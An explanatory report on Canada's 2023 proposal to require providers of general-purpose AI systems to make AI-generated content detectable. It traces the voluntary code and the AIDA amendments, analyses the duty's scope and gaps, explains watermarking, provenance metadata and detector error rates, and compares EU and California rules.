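# Canada's 2023 proposal to make AI-generated content detectable by the public

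## How the proposal came about

On 28 November 2023, François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's minister of innovation, science and industry, sent a parliamentary committee draft amendments to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). One of them, paragraph 7(1)(g) of the amended act, was meant to help the public recognise AI-generated text, images, audio and video. It would have applied to general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which are designed for many fields and many purposes. Whoever first put such a system on the market (the provider) would have had to make best efforts to ensure that people could identify its output as AI-generated, either unaided or with free software. This detectability duty never became law because the bill containing AIDA died in January 2025.

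A minister's draft amendments have no legal force. In the Canadian House of Commons, a committee takes up a bill after second reading, the vote on its general principle. The committee hears witnesses and then reviews the text clause by clause. Members move and vote on changes only during that review. Champagne did not sit on the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU), so a member would have had to move his text for him. The space after "Moved by" is blank on the motions he sent. Even an amendment the committee adopts is not binding until both houses pass the bill and it comes into force.

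Most schemes for making AI output identifiable rely on a mark. A watermark is a signal in the content itself, either visible, like a logo in the corner of a picture, or hidden in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words. Provenance metadata accompanies a file and records where the file came from and how people edited it. A detector is software that tests whether content is AI-generated, either by reading a mark or, if it finds none, by statistical inference from the content alone.

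### A bill from before ChatGPT

AIDA was Part 3 of Bill C-27, which the government introduced on 16 June 2022 (Parliament of Canada, *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*, 2022). The rest of the bill dealt mainly with privacy. AIDA's two purposes were to set common requirements for AI systems in international and interprovincial trade and to prohibit conduct that may cause serious harm (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, 2023). It did not apply to federal government institutions.

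The bill already covered generative AI, since its 2022 definition of an AI system, which the law firm AHBL quotes, included technology that processes data "in order to generate content". But the main duties fell on those responsible for "high-impact" systems, which the government had left to later regulations to define. The nearest thing to a rule about output was a duty to publish a plain-language description of a high-impact system, including, as the law firm Blakes explained, the types of content that its makers meant it to generate. Readers might have learned from such a description that a system produced photographs, but it would not have helped them tell where a particular photograph came from.

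Timing explains much of this, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five months after the bill's introduction. By January 2023 the service had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Its popularity surprised legislators in the European Union as well, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The government's approach to drafting explains the rest. Champagne later told the INDU committee that the government had deliberately written a flexible bill because a prescriptive one could be obsolete within a few years, and that regulations and codes could be updated as the technology changed.

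In March 2023, when the Canadian government published a guide to the bill, it had still not addressed generative systems as a category. The *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* includes "deepfake" images, audio and video among the incidents that had eroded public trust in AI. But it lists only four kinds of system as being of interest for regulation: screening tools for jobs and services, biometric systems, systems that influence behaviour at scale (such as content recommendation), and systems critical to health and safety. Chatbots and image generators are not on the list. Transparency, in the document, means telling the public how high-impact systems are being used.

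According to the companion document's timetable, the government expected to spend at least two years after royal assent on consultation and drafting, so AIDA would come into force no sooner than 2025. Any rules for ChatGPT in 2023 would therefore have to come from something other than AIDA.

### The voluntary code

In August 2023, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department responsible for the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), opened a consultation on a voluntary code for industry. In the discussion paper, *Canadian Guardrails for Generative AI* (2023), the Government of Canada offered the code as an interim step and committed to prioritizing the regulation of generative AI if AIDA passed. It also noted that the G7 countries had begun joint discussions on generative AI and that President Biden had announced voluntary commitments from large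 American AI companies in July.

The detectability duty first appeared as a single line in this paper. Anyone who developed or deployed a generative AI system would offer a "reliable and freely available" way to detect its output, such as watermarking. This was the broadest of the four versions that the government produced in 2023. It covered text as well as pictures and made no exception for systems that only a company's own staff could use. It also set a standard for how well the method worked, since one that often failed would hardly have counted as reliable. Under a separate line on chatbots, operators would clearly identify any system that people could mistake for a human. The government kept a similar rule alongside the content rule in every later version.

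Between 10 August and 15 September the department held seven roundtables, and it received 24 written submissions. According to ISED's summary, *What We Heard*, 92 groups and individuals gave feedback. Many wanted a narrower code. Some wanted it to cover only "frontier systems", those more capable than the general-purpose systems of the day, and others only sensitive settings such as health care. Some said that the risks in the discussion paper applied mostly to systems open to the general public, and that tools for use inside an organisation should be left out. Participants also found the distinction between "deployers" and "operators" unclear.

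Respondents also doubted that small firms could manage measures such as multiple lines of defence or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and some feared that investors would judge them against an impractical code even though signing it was voluntary. The summary contains no views for or against watermarking or any other form of detection. Under transparency, it says respondents disagreed about how much developers should disclose about their training data and system design.

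Champagne launched the finished code in Montréal on 27 September. The Government of Canada's news release, *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023), called it a "critical bridge" to the legislation. The code (ISED, 2023) assigned each measure to developers or to managers (those who run a system once it is in use), and separated systems available to the public from advanced generative systems in general. The detection commitment had narrowed to cover only developers of systems for public use, so it did not apply to a company that built a generator for its corporate clients or to one that only ran someone else's system.

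The other change was a qualifying phrase. Developers would still provide a reliable and free method of detecting AI-generated content, but "with a near-term focus on audio-visual content". This did not exempt text, but it allowed developers to address it later.

The restriction to public systems matches what some participants had asked for. The consultation summary contains no similar request for the phrase about audio-visual content, but the phrase fits ISED's examples of the danger in the code's introduction, which are realistic images and video and the impersonation of real people's voices.

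The commitment's effect depended on which firms signed the code. Some respondents had doubted that firms would adhere to a voluntary code, and ISED's list of 46 signatories partly supports that doubt. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, and Resemble AI, which makes synthetic voices, both signed. The code's introduction mentions ChatGPT, DALL·E 2 and Midjourney, but neither OpenAI, which makes the first two, nor the company Midjourney is on the list. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft took part in the consultation but are not on the list either. Only legislation, then, was likely to make a Canadian detection rule effective for the best-known generators.

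### From the code to a draft law

On 26 September, the day before the launch, Champagne opened the INDU committee's study of Bill C-27 by announcing amendments. The official transcript, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023), records him listing five changes to AIDA, one of them "specific and distinct obligations for general-purpose AI systems like ChatGPT". None of the five concerned identifying AI-generated content.

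Champagne did not bring any legal text to the committee. Brian Masse, a New Democrat, asked how witnesses could respond to ideas rather than legal text. Champagne answered that the wording would come at clause-by-clause study, which takes place after witnesses have testified. Michael Geist (2023), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, wrote that the minister had broken the hearings "before they had really begun". Two days after Champagne appeared, the committee adopted a motion calling for the drafts to be produced.

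The duty first appeared as a proposal for legislation in a descriptive annex to a letter dated 3 October 2023. In the French text of the annex, ISED wrote that people who develop general-purpose systems producing text or audio-visual content "doivent s'efforcer" (must endeavour) to ensure that the public can identify it. The law firm Gowling WLG left out "endeavour" in its English summary of the letter, which described amendments "to ensure Canadians can identify AI-generated content".

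The October wording was stricter than the code in some ways and looser in others. A company could decline to sign the code, but it could not have opted out of a statute. The new wording again treated text the same as pictures and sound, and it was no longer limited to systems for public use. But signatories to the code had promised a reliable method of detection, while the October wording required developers only to try to make the content recognisable to the public. The annex did not specify a method for doing this, free or otherwise.

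This brief description did not satisfy the opposition. At the House of Commons committee's meeting of 17 October, the Conservative industry critic, Rick Perkins, complained that without legal wording there were "only vague generalities". He also read the passage on general-purpose systems as a plan for later regulations rather than for changes to the act. His reading was understandable but not quite right. The annex does refer to amendments, but it makes most of the duties on these systems subject to regulations that nobody had yet written. The committee asked for the full text of the privacy amendments and agreed to wait for the text of the AIDA amendments until its hearings turned to AI.

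Champagne sent the AIDA text on 28 November. Paragraph 7(1)(g) kept the standard of effort from October and restored the free tool from the code, now as one of two ways the public might identify the output. In the guide accompanying the amendments, ISED attributed the softer standard to the state of the technology, calling the technical feasibility of watermarking "a work in progress". According to openparliament.ca, the committee's chair, Joël Lightbound, told members on 5 December that the AI amendments had been released and that they had copies. Witnesses could then comment on the actual wording for the first time.

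### The government's reason

The argument for the duty changed less than the wording of the duty. On 26 September Champagne told the committee that systems like ChatGPT could spread fake images and videos on an unprecedented scale and that Canadian law was not set up to deal with this. The introduction to the code, from the same week, warned of deception on a scale that could damage democratic institutions and the criminal justice system. The November guide linked the ability to generate "undetectable synthetic content" to the spread of disinformation and to the functioning of "societal and democratic institutions".

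By November, however, ISED was describing a wider problem that included text, audio, images and video. It was concerned with content that appears either to depict real humans, such as a forged video of a politician, or to be the work of real humans, such as an essay or product review that passes for a person's own writing. A rule about audio-visual content would not cover that kind of writing. This partly explains why text, which the code had put off, returned in the legislation.

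AIDA's definition of harm was also a poor fit for harm to democratic institutions. In the text that Austin and colleagues compiled, "harm" means physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual, and the November amendments did not change that definition. A false recording could mislead many voters without harming any of them in these ways. The general duties to assess and reduce "risks of harm" would not have suited such a case well, so a separate provision on output made sense, whether or not the drafters had this gap in mind.

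ISED called the danger "well-documented" but cited no study for it in that passage. A few paragraphs later in the same guide, it wrote that the full implications of high-quality synthetic media at negligible cost were "currently unclear". It presented paragraph 7(1)(g) as "a starting point" that regulations would refine.

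## What a provider would have had to do

Paragraph 7(1)(g) was one of nine conditions that a provider would have had to meet before putting a general-purpose system on the market. Its effect would have depended on the surrounding clauses, which dealt with outside checks, existing systems, later changes and penalties. The running example for these clauses is a foreign company that already sells Canadians a subscription to an assistant that generates text and pictures.

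### Which systems the duty covered

The definition of a general-purpose system includes systems designed to be adapted to many purposes, even ones their developers did not have in mind. It depends on design and sets no minimum for computing power, number of users or degree of risk, and the assistant meets it easily. Cohere's *Submission to the Committee for Study of AIDA* (2024) asked for a narrower definition, limited to systems actually capable of serving a variety of purposes. Barry Sookman, a lawyer who had testified to the INDU committee before the text came out, thought the definition would probably cover translation services, music generators and logo-design tools. It may not cover a tool that only draws logos, since drawing logos for many industries is arguably one purpose, but the definition does not specify how different the purposes must be.

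Section 5.1 would have limited the act to systems that someone makes available or operates in the course of international or interprovincial trade. ISED explained that a company would therefore not have had to show compliance during research and development. A foreign head office would not have exempted a company. Guilmain, Wagner and Antaki (2024), in *Gowling WLG Primer on AI Regulation in Canada*, expected the act to reach organisations with a "real and substantial connection to Canada", as the federal privacy statute for the private sector does. Selling subscriptions to Canadians would very likely have been enough. The act would not have covered a generator sold and used within a single province, although Sookman pointed out that AI products almost always cross provincial borders, often because they run on public clouds. The original bill, the Government of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation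 Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022), also excluded products controlled by the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies.

The last condition is that the system generates digital output consisting of text, images, audio or video. This includes content that could not deceive anyone, such as a cartoon dragon, and text as short as a two-line email. There is no exception for systems sold only to businesses.

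### Best efforts and prescribed measures

The duty has two parts. The first, in subparagraph 7(1)(g)(i), is to use best efforts to ensure that the public can identify AI output, either unaided or with free public software. A visible label on a picture would work for people who have no software. A hidden watermark would need a free detector, though the provider could rely on someone else's if it worked. The public would need to be able to tell that an AI system made the picture, but not which one.

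The clause refers to output that members of the public can detect, a wider group than the "users" in Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023), a law firm's summary. A notice on the assistant's own screen would not have been enough, because someone who receives one of the assistant's pictures from a friend is a member of the public but not a user.

The amendments do not define "best efforts". ISED asked only for "meaningful steps", such as watermarking, because the technology was still developing. A provider whose output remained hard to identify would not automatically have broken the law, since compliance would have depended on what it had tried. It is less clear whether it would have had to use the most durable watermark available even if that made its pictures slightly worse or doubled its costs. The clause does not mention cost or make any allowance for small firms, although another part of the amendments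 required the Commissioner who would enforce the act to take the nature and size of businesses into account.

The second limb, subparagraph 7(1)(g)(ii), requires the provider to have taken all measures prescribed by regulation for the same purpose. It does not contain the words "best efforts", so if a regulation had required image generators to embed a certain kind of watermark, a provider that sincerely tried but failed to do so would have contravened the subparagraph. But regulations could prescribe only measures, so a provider that took all of them would have satisfied this limb even if people still could not recognise the output.

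ISED planned to update the regulations regularly to keep up with the state of the art. Section 37.1 would have allowed different rules for different categories of system, so the government could have started with image generators and left text for later. In effect, Parliament would have enacted a loose obligation, and the federal cabinet could have made it stricter step by step without a new bill. Sookman objected to this way of legislating in general because the amendments contained no principles to guide or limit the regulations.

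Both requirements must be met before the system first goes on the market. Section 7 does not require a provider to improve its watermark as the technology advances, or even to keep the free detector online. Regulations could have added these duties, since sections 8 and 8.2 allow further measures for anyone who supplies or operates a general-purpose system.

### Outside assessment and records

Before launch, the provider would also have needed a third party to assess its compliance with the other eight conditions, including detectability. Regulations would have set the assessor's qualifications and the assessment method. Paragraph 7(1)(i) requires an assessment but not a favourable result, and the provider would not have had to send the report to the government or wait for approval. Ignoring an unfavourable report would still have been dangerous, because the provider would have launched the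 system knowing of the problem.

Cohere argued that third-party assessments before launch were expensive, that few experts could do them, and that only systems posing a significant risk should need them. Oddly, the amendments were less strict on this point for high-impact systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Section 10, which covers those systems, does not require a third-party assessment before launch.

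Subsection 7(2) requires records showing that the provider has met the detectability duty. For the assistant, these would presumably include tests of the watermark and the reasons for rejecting other methods. Such records matter more under a best-efforts standard than under a fixed one, because an inspector has to judge the effort as well as the result. The compulsory records do not include the third-party assessment itself, although regulations could have added it.

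### Systems already on sale and later changes

The assistant in the example was on the market before the act, so subsection 7(3) would have given the company until a date set by regulation to comply. The amendments don't specify the date or a maximum delay. Every existing general-purpose system would eventually have had to meet section 7. Cohere wanted the act to apply to older systems only if someone significantly modified them after it came into force.

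Section 8.1 deals with modifications. It treats a changed system as a distinct one, which must meet section 7 from the beginning, if the change could have any of five effects:

- The risks of harm or biased output could be different.
- The provider's measures against those risks could be less effective.
- The plain-language description of the system is no longer accurate.
- The detectability measures prescribed by regulation could no longer be effective.
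- Other prescribed measures could no longer be required.

ISED described section 8.1 as covering only changes "so substantial" that they alter how a system would meet its obligations. The word "substantial" is not in the clause, and Cohere asked for a materiality threshold so that inconsequential changes would not trigger new duties. A distinct system that first appears after the act comes into force is not an existing system, so an update could also have ended the company's grace period early. The grace period might have been little help for an assistant updated every few months.

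The fourth effect on the list has a gap, because paragraph 8.1(2)(d) refers only to measures under the second limb, those prescribed by regulation. Suppose no regulation exists yet and the company has chosen its own watermark to satisfy the first limb. If it then updates its image model and the free detector can no longer read the watermark, paragraph 8.1(2)(d) does not apply.

An update that broke the assistant's watermark might still have made it a new system in law through one of the other effects. If the company had counted the watermark among its measures against risk, those measures would now be less effective. If it had mentioned the watermark in the public description, the description would now be wrong. Losing the watermark could also create a different risk of harm to individuals, for instance by making fraud easier. If none of these applied, the updated assistant would remain the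 same system in law, and the company had already made its best efforts before launch. On the wording alone, the company could have let its watermark fail without breaching section 7. The Commissioner might have replied that a watermark destroyed by the first routine update was never the product of best efforts. That argument would be strongest if the company had planned the update before launch, and weak if the watermark failed years later. ISED's guide to the amendments does not explain why the first limb was left out.

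### The operator's fallback duty

A provider often supplies a system that another business runs, as when a bank offers the assistant to its customers under the bank's own name. Under paragraph 8.2(1)(a), an operator with reasonable grounds to believe that any step in subsection 7(1) has not been taken must ensure that the requirements are met and keep the records. If the bank learned that the company had done nothing to make the pictures identifiable, the bank would also be responsible for ensuring that this requirement was met.

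The bank might have had few ways to solve the problem. It could have added a visible label to the pictures, but it could not easily have built a watermark into another company's model. Otherwise, it could have pressed that company to act or stopped using the assistant. A business that only resold the assistant would have had less to do. Section 8 would have required it to pass on or publish the plain-language description and to take any measures prescribed for suppliers.

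It was also unclear who counted as an operator. In its March 2023 companion document, the Government of Canada had described managing a system's operations as supervising it in use, including starting and stopping it, controlling access to its output and changing its settings. The amendments did not adopt this description as a definition. The bank and the company might both be operators under it if the company hosted the model and the bank controlled what customers saw. Cohere asked for definitions and also wanted to reverse the order of responsibility, making the downstream business responsible for detectability, with support from the model's developer.

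### Audits, orders and fines

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, an official within ISED, would have enforced the duty. The Commissioner could first order a company to explain whether it considered its system general-purpose. If there were reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken the rules or was likely to, the Commissioner could then audit it, or order it to audit itself or hire an independent auditor at its own expense. In an audit, the Commissioner could enter business premises, demand information and test the system. An auditor could have generated some pictures with the assistant and checked whether the free detector recognised them.

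After an audit, the minister could order the company to correct a contravention, or to withdraw the system if compliance was impossible in the circumstances. The power to order withdrawal suits the duty to carry out prescribed measures better than the duty to make best efforts, because a company that cannot carry out a prescribed measure is in breach, while one that has made its best efforts and failed is not.

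Champagne's amendments left the penalty clauses alone, as the consolidated text by Austin and colleagues shows. Section 30 of the original bill makes it an offence to contravene any of sections 6 to 12, a range that takes in the new section 7 and the operator's duty in section 8.2. For a company, the maximum fine depends on how the Crown prosecutes:

| Procedure | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|
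| Indictment (the more serious procedure) | $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue, whichever is greater |
| Summary conviction | $5 million or 2% of gross global revenue, whichever is greater |

The bill also provided for administrative penalties, which a regulator can impose without a prosecution, but left the amounts and the list of violations to regulations. In the companion document, the Government of Canada promised to focus on education and voluntary compliance in the first years. Public prosecutors, not the minister, would have decided whether to bring charges and would have had to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

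Subsection 30(4) provided a defence for anyone who could establish that they had exercised due diligence to prevent the offence. This added little to the first requirement, because a company that had made its best efforts would not have committed an offence, but it softened the second. If the assistant's software had failed to apply a compulsory watermark without anyone noticing, despite careful testing, the company would have contravened the act but might have escaped conviction. The minister could still have ordered it to repair the fault.

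### Where the duty stopped

Section 7 would have applied to a voice-cloning app only if the app met the general-purpose definition. An app built only to let people record birthday greetings in a relative's voice has one purpose, so it would not have been covered, however convincing the voice. A cloning service built for film studios, call centres and audiobook publishers might have qualified, though the risk of impersonation is much the same. Sookman noted that the new transparency rules did not address the misuse of people's names, likenesses or voices.

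The app would not have come under the duty as a high-impact system either. Section 10 has no equivalent of paragraph 7(1)(g), and voice cloning is not in the schedule of high-impact uses anyway. A system could be both general-purpose and high-impact, and would then have had to meet section 7 as well. But if a specialised high-impact system wrote letters rejecting job applicants, for example, the proposal would not have required those letters to be identifiable. The system's operator would only have had to publish a description that included the types of output it generated.

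It is harder to tell whether paragraph 7(1)(g) would cover models with downloadable weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers. The paragraph applies to systems, and the companion document had treated a published model as less than a complete system. It gave the example of a university researcher who publishes a model and takes on no obligations by doing so. A fully working system would be covered even if its maker gave open access to it.

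The amendments kept the distinction between systems and models but did little to clarify it. They define an AI system as one that uses "a model", and define a "machine learning model" separately. Fasken found the relation between the two terms unclear. Section 9 regulates machine learning models directly, but only those offered for incorporation into high-impact systems, and it contains no detectability duty. A company could therefore probably have published only the weights of an image model without meeting paragraph 7(1)(g), while a business that built them into a general-purpose image service would have become the provider of that service. Sookman, by contrast, expected the act to impose obligations on open-source developers of general-purpose AI, in Canada and abroad.

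If the weights came packaged with working software, the publisher might have been a provider after all. If a separate piece of code applied the watermark, many users could then have switched it off. The amendments leave open whether best efforts would have required a mark that was harder to remove.

Section 7 bound the provider, and nothing in the amendments prohibited a user from cropping a label out of a picture or stripping a file's metadata. Even a business that did this might have avoided liability. Cohere warned that a mark could disappear without the provider's knowledge when a customer deployed the system. If regulations had prescribed the mark, disabling it could have made the altered system a distinct one under section 8.1, with new obligations for whoever put it on the market. If the provider had chosen the mark voluntarily, the gap described earlier would have remained. The operator's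 fallback duty would not clearly have helped, because it depended on grounds to believe that the provider had failed to act, and in this case the provider had acted.

A platform that hosted the content, such as a social media site, would have had no detectability duty either, because carrying the assistant's pictures does not make the assistant available. The schedule lists systems that moderate or rank content on such platforms, but this subjects them to the rules on high-impact systems, which concern harm, bias and reliability. Those rules do not require a platform to look for a watermark, show it to readers or preserve it when someone uploads a file. A platform that offered its own general-purpose image generator would have had the same duties as any other provider.

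### The separate rule for conversations

The new section 6 covers some of the systems that section 7 misses. It applies whenever a person communicating with an AI system could foreseeably believe that it is human. The operator must then ensure that the system clearly tells them, without delay, that it is an AI system. The rule covers every AI system within the act, whether or not it is general-purpose, and has no "best efforts" qualification. The only exception is for consumer products that people use through a physical device, such as a talking toy, if the device or its packaging carries a prominent written notice.

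Disclosure in a conversation is simpler than marking content because the operator controls the conversation. The two rules also protect different people. If a cloned voice spoke to someone by phone on behalf of a business, section 6 would require disclosure, even though the app had only one purpose. If somebody used the same app to make a recording and posted it online, section 6 would not apply, because listeners would not be communicating with the system. The assistant would come under both sections. It might have to tell its user that it was an AI system, but if the user copied its essay into an email, only paragraph 7(1)(g) could help the recipient.

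## Whether people could have identified the output

Paragraph 7(1)(g) allowed for people to identify AI output either unaided or with free software. Experiments from 2025 suggest that people often cannot recognise a well-made AI picture unaided, so in practice a provider would have needed a visible label or a working detector. Detectors that read hidden marks are realistic for pictures, sound and video but much weaker for ordinary text, which the duty covered equally.

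### Recognition without software

*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) describes an online experiment in which 165 people classified images as real or AI-generated. They completed 233 sessions, each with 20 images drawn from a set of 120 difficult cases. The real images came from CC12M, a large collection of captioned web images, and Midjourney generated the rest. Average accuracy was 54%, where guessing would give 50%. People who tried again improved only slightly.

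Those were hard cases, and people took only 7.3 seconds on average to judge each one. Participants did better in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), where they identified 76% of AI-generated images and 74% of real photographs. But accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%, and the scores near 100% were for pictures with obvious faults. The best score for a real photograph was 92%, partly because a real photograph rarely contains anything that proves it is real. Image generators have improved since then, so people would probably do no better today.

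*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on AI-generated legal evidence, describes a large cross-country study in which people often scored at or below chance when trying to identify AI-generated images, audio and text. It also cites 2023 work by Labajová that found a wide gap between how well people thought they could spot AI-generated content and how well they did.

People don't have to judge for themselves whether content is AI-generated if it has a label they can see or hear, such as a caption on a picture or a spoken notice at the start of a recording. Such a label works even for people who have no reason to be suspicious. It would have been the simplest way for a provider to meet the duty, as long as it stayed on.

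*Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a 2026 Government of Canada consultation paper, warns that people might start ignoring labels that appear everywhere, or assume that unlabelled content is authentic. The second mistake would have been a particular risk under the 2023 proposal, because it did not require single-purpose generators to label anything. The paper also describes how Meta's early labels marked photographs as AI-generated when people had only retouched them. Critics found the label too broad to mean much, and Meta adjusted its policy.

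### How the software works

A hidden watermark in a picture consists of small changes to many pixels. People do not notice the changes, but a detector with the right key or model can find the pattern. Google's SynthID puts hidden watermarks in images, audio, video and text. A provider can add a watermark during generation or to the finished file.

Text has much less room for a hidden signal. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and several candidates are usually plausible. In one common design, a secret key divides the candidates into two groups at each step, and the system favours one group. The detector then counts how many of the text's tokens come from that group.

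This kind of watermark is much easier to detect in long texts than in short ones. Suppose human writing uses the favoured group half the time and watermarked writing uses it 65% of the time. In a 20-word message, 65% is 13 words, and a human writer would reach 13 or more by chance about 13% of the time. In a 400-word essay, it is 260 words, which would happen by chance less than once in a hundred million essays. A two-line email is therefore almost impossible to mark reliably, but paragraph 7(1)(g) made no exception for it. Rewriting can also weaken the signal in a longer text. The Government of Canada describes text watermarks as brittle and easy to remove, and methods for the other media as comparatively well developed.

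Provenance metadata is a record added to a file without changing the picture or sound. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include major technology companies, has written a specification for attaching such records securely. The software that creates the record adds a digital signature, a cryptographic code that no longer matches if someone alters the record. TechInformed, a technology news site, pointed out that this does not stop anyone from removing the record. One remedy is to keep a copy of the record elsewhere and use a watermark in the picture to find it. Text pasted into a message has no file to carry a record.

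Statistical detectors look for patterns that are more common in AI output than in human work. They can be used on content that was never marked or has lost its mark, but they give only an estimate. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted to help companies comply with EU law, describes this kind of detection as not yet mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements. A Canadian provider that offered only statistical detection would have had a weak claim to best efforts, at least for pictures, where better methods exist.

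Free access to detection tools also differs by medium. California now requires providers to offer the public a free tool for checking images, audio and video. Companies that sign the European code promise free detection, and must make it available to the general public if the public may see the content. But they may restrict the detector for text watermarks to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because its results could mislead other people. The restriction is meant to last only until better methods arrive. A text watermark that only experts could check would not have met the Canadian wording.

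### What the error rates would mean

Even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms if most of the content it checks is human-made. A hypothetical detector might catch 95% of AI-made items and wrongly flag 1% of human-made ones. If 100 of 10,000 items were AI-made, it would correctly flag 95 items and wrongly flag 99, so slightly more than half of its flags would be mistakes. If 5,000 were AI-made, it would correctly flag 4,750 and wrongly flag 50.

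People working unaided would do far worse on the first collection. At the accuracy rates in *Characterizing Photorealism*, they would identify 76 of the 100 AI-made items but also mistake about 2,570 of the 9,900 human-made ones for AI-made.

A false flag can lead a teacher to accuse an honest student of cheating or let a politician dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Providers can reduce false flags by requiring a stronger match before the detector reports a watermark, but the detector will then miss more AI items. With a false-flag rate of one in 10,000, the detector in the example would wrongly flag about one item instead of 99.

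If every provider offers its own detector, someone who finds a suspicious picture also has to try them all, because they usually do not know which system might have made it. Suppose there are 20 detectors, each of which wrongly flags 1% of human-made pictures, and their errors are independent. The chance that all 20 correctly pass a human-made picture is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so at least one will wrongly flag it about 18% of the time. This combined rate would be lower if the detectors tended to wrongly flag the same pictures. If their errors are independent, bringing it down to 1% would require each detector to wrongly flag only about one human-made picture in 2,000.

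The Canadian amendments did not require a common detector, although regulations might have. The European code allows companies to share detection tools, and California lets a provider direct users to a suitable third-party tool. Massin (2026) wrote in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that Google had been working with Apple, NVIDIA, OpenAI and other developers to promote trust across platforms. If several large developers used the same watermark, people would have fewer detectors to try.

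Regulators have not yet agreed on how to check such figures. Until recognised benchmarks exist, the European code lets companies rely on their own documented tests, which the authorities can review.

### The European and Californian duties

Two laws now in force impose duties similar to the one Canada proposed. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers marking and detection, and companies can voluntarily follow the code of practice to show that they comply. The California AI Transparency Act dates from 2024, but the state rewrote much of it through SB 1000 (text in CalMatters, 2026).

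| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers of AI systems that generate synthetic content | Anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California |
| Media covered | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video |
| Main duty | Mark output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or altered | Embed a hidden disclosure and offer a free tool to check for it |
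| In force | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 for systems with over a million monthly users, 30 September 2026 for smaller ones |

Neither law is limited to general-purpose systems. A single-purpose voice-cloning app, which the Canadian duty would not have covered, falls under Article 50 and, if it is open to the public in California, under the state's law too. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the California act does not apply to products that provide only video games without user-generated content, and it exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029.

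"Detectable" means different things in the two laws. Article 50 requires output to be "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", using technical methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Unlike the Canadian clause, it expressly takes cost into account. To meet these requirements, companies that sign the code must use both signed metadata and a hidden watermark for most pictures, audio and video, because neither is sufficient alone. Plain text needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no mark.

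In California, a provider's tool has to be able to tell only whether the provider's own system made or altered the content. The hidden disclosure must name the provider and the system version and give the date and time. It must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. SB 1000 renamed the free checker from "AI detection tool" to "disclosure verification tool", which is more accurate because a picture could still have come from another company's system if the tool finds nothing.

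The Canadian proposal did not clearly require a provider to keep its free detector running. Under the European code, a company that signs may retire a detector only if the replacement works at least as well and can still read the old marks. If the company closes or stops offering detection, it must give the detector to the authorities.

Neither law relies on providers to visibly label everything. In the EU, businesses that use AI systems must label deepfakes and some published text on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone has editorial responsibility for it. In California, SB 1000 removed the requirement that providers offer users an optional visible label, so Californians may see no sign that a picture is AI-generated unless they check it. From January 2027, large platforms will have to let users inspect provenance information within the platform,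 according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026).

In California, Governor Gavin Newsom has also signed into law a ban on deleting digital watermarks, according to the Governor's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

Both laws are very new. California's law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but the Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) postponed the date to August. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Content generated before 2 August does not need a mark, as the law firm Reed Smith noted, so a lot of unmarked material will remain online.

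The maximum EU fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). AIDA's more serious procedure has the same percentage. TechInformed reported in August that California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately.

The early evidence from Europe mostly shows what companies intend to do. The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed the code by 18 November, and that 103 of them had signed the section for providers, which is also open to firms that sell marking and detection tools. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which did not sign Canada's 2023 code, have signed that section. Midjourney has not, but Article 50 applies whether or not a company signs. A signature does not show that a company's marks survive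 ordinary use or that its detector works. In its consultation paper, the Government of Canada found only limited evidence that laws of this kind had made the public better at identifying AI-generated content.

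## How witnesses received the proposal and how the bill ended

Witnesses who spoke to the INDU committee about identifying AI output generally favoured the idea, but many of them and many others disliked AIDA as a whole. The bill died before members could vote on paragraph 7(1)(g). Canada still does not require AI developers to make their systems' output identifiable. The government's current bill would instead require social media services to label some AI output.

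### Before the wording was public

When the committee met on 2 November 2023, it had Champagne's October letter but not the text of the AI amendments. Sam Andrey, managing director of The Dais, a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, used the voluntary code to explain what the bill could do about misinformation. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #94 for Industry, Science and Technology*, he described watermarking as a way for people to detect manipulated images and videos or deepfakes. He expected it to become very important as people lost the ability to trust their own eyes.

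Andrey also supported labels on free-speech grounds. Misinformation is often legal, so he preferred adding context to removing content. Manipulated pictures would still circulate, but people would know they had been manipulated. His examples were all visual, and he did not discuss AI-written text.

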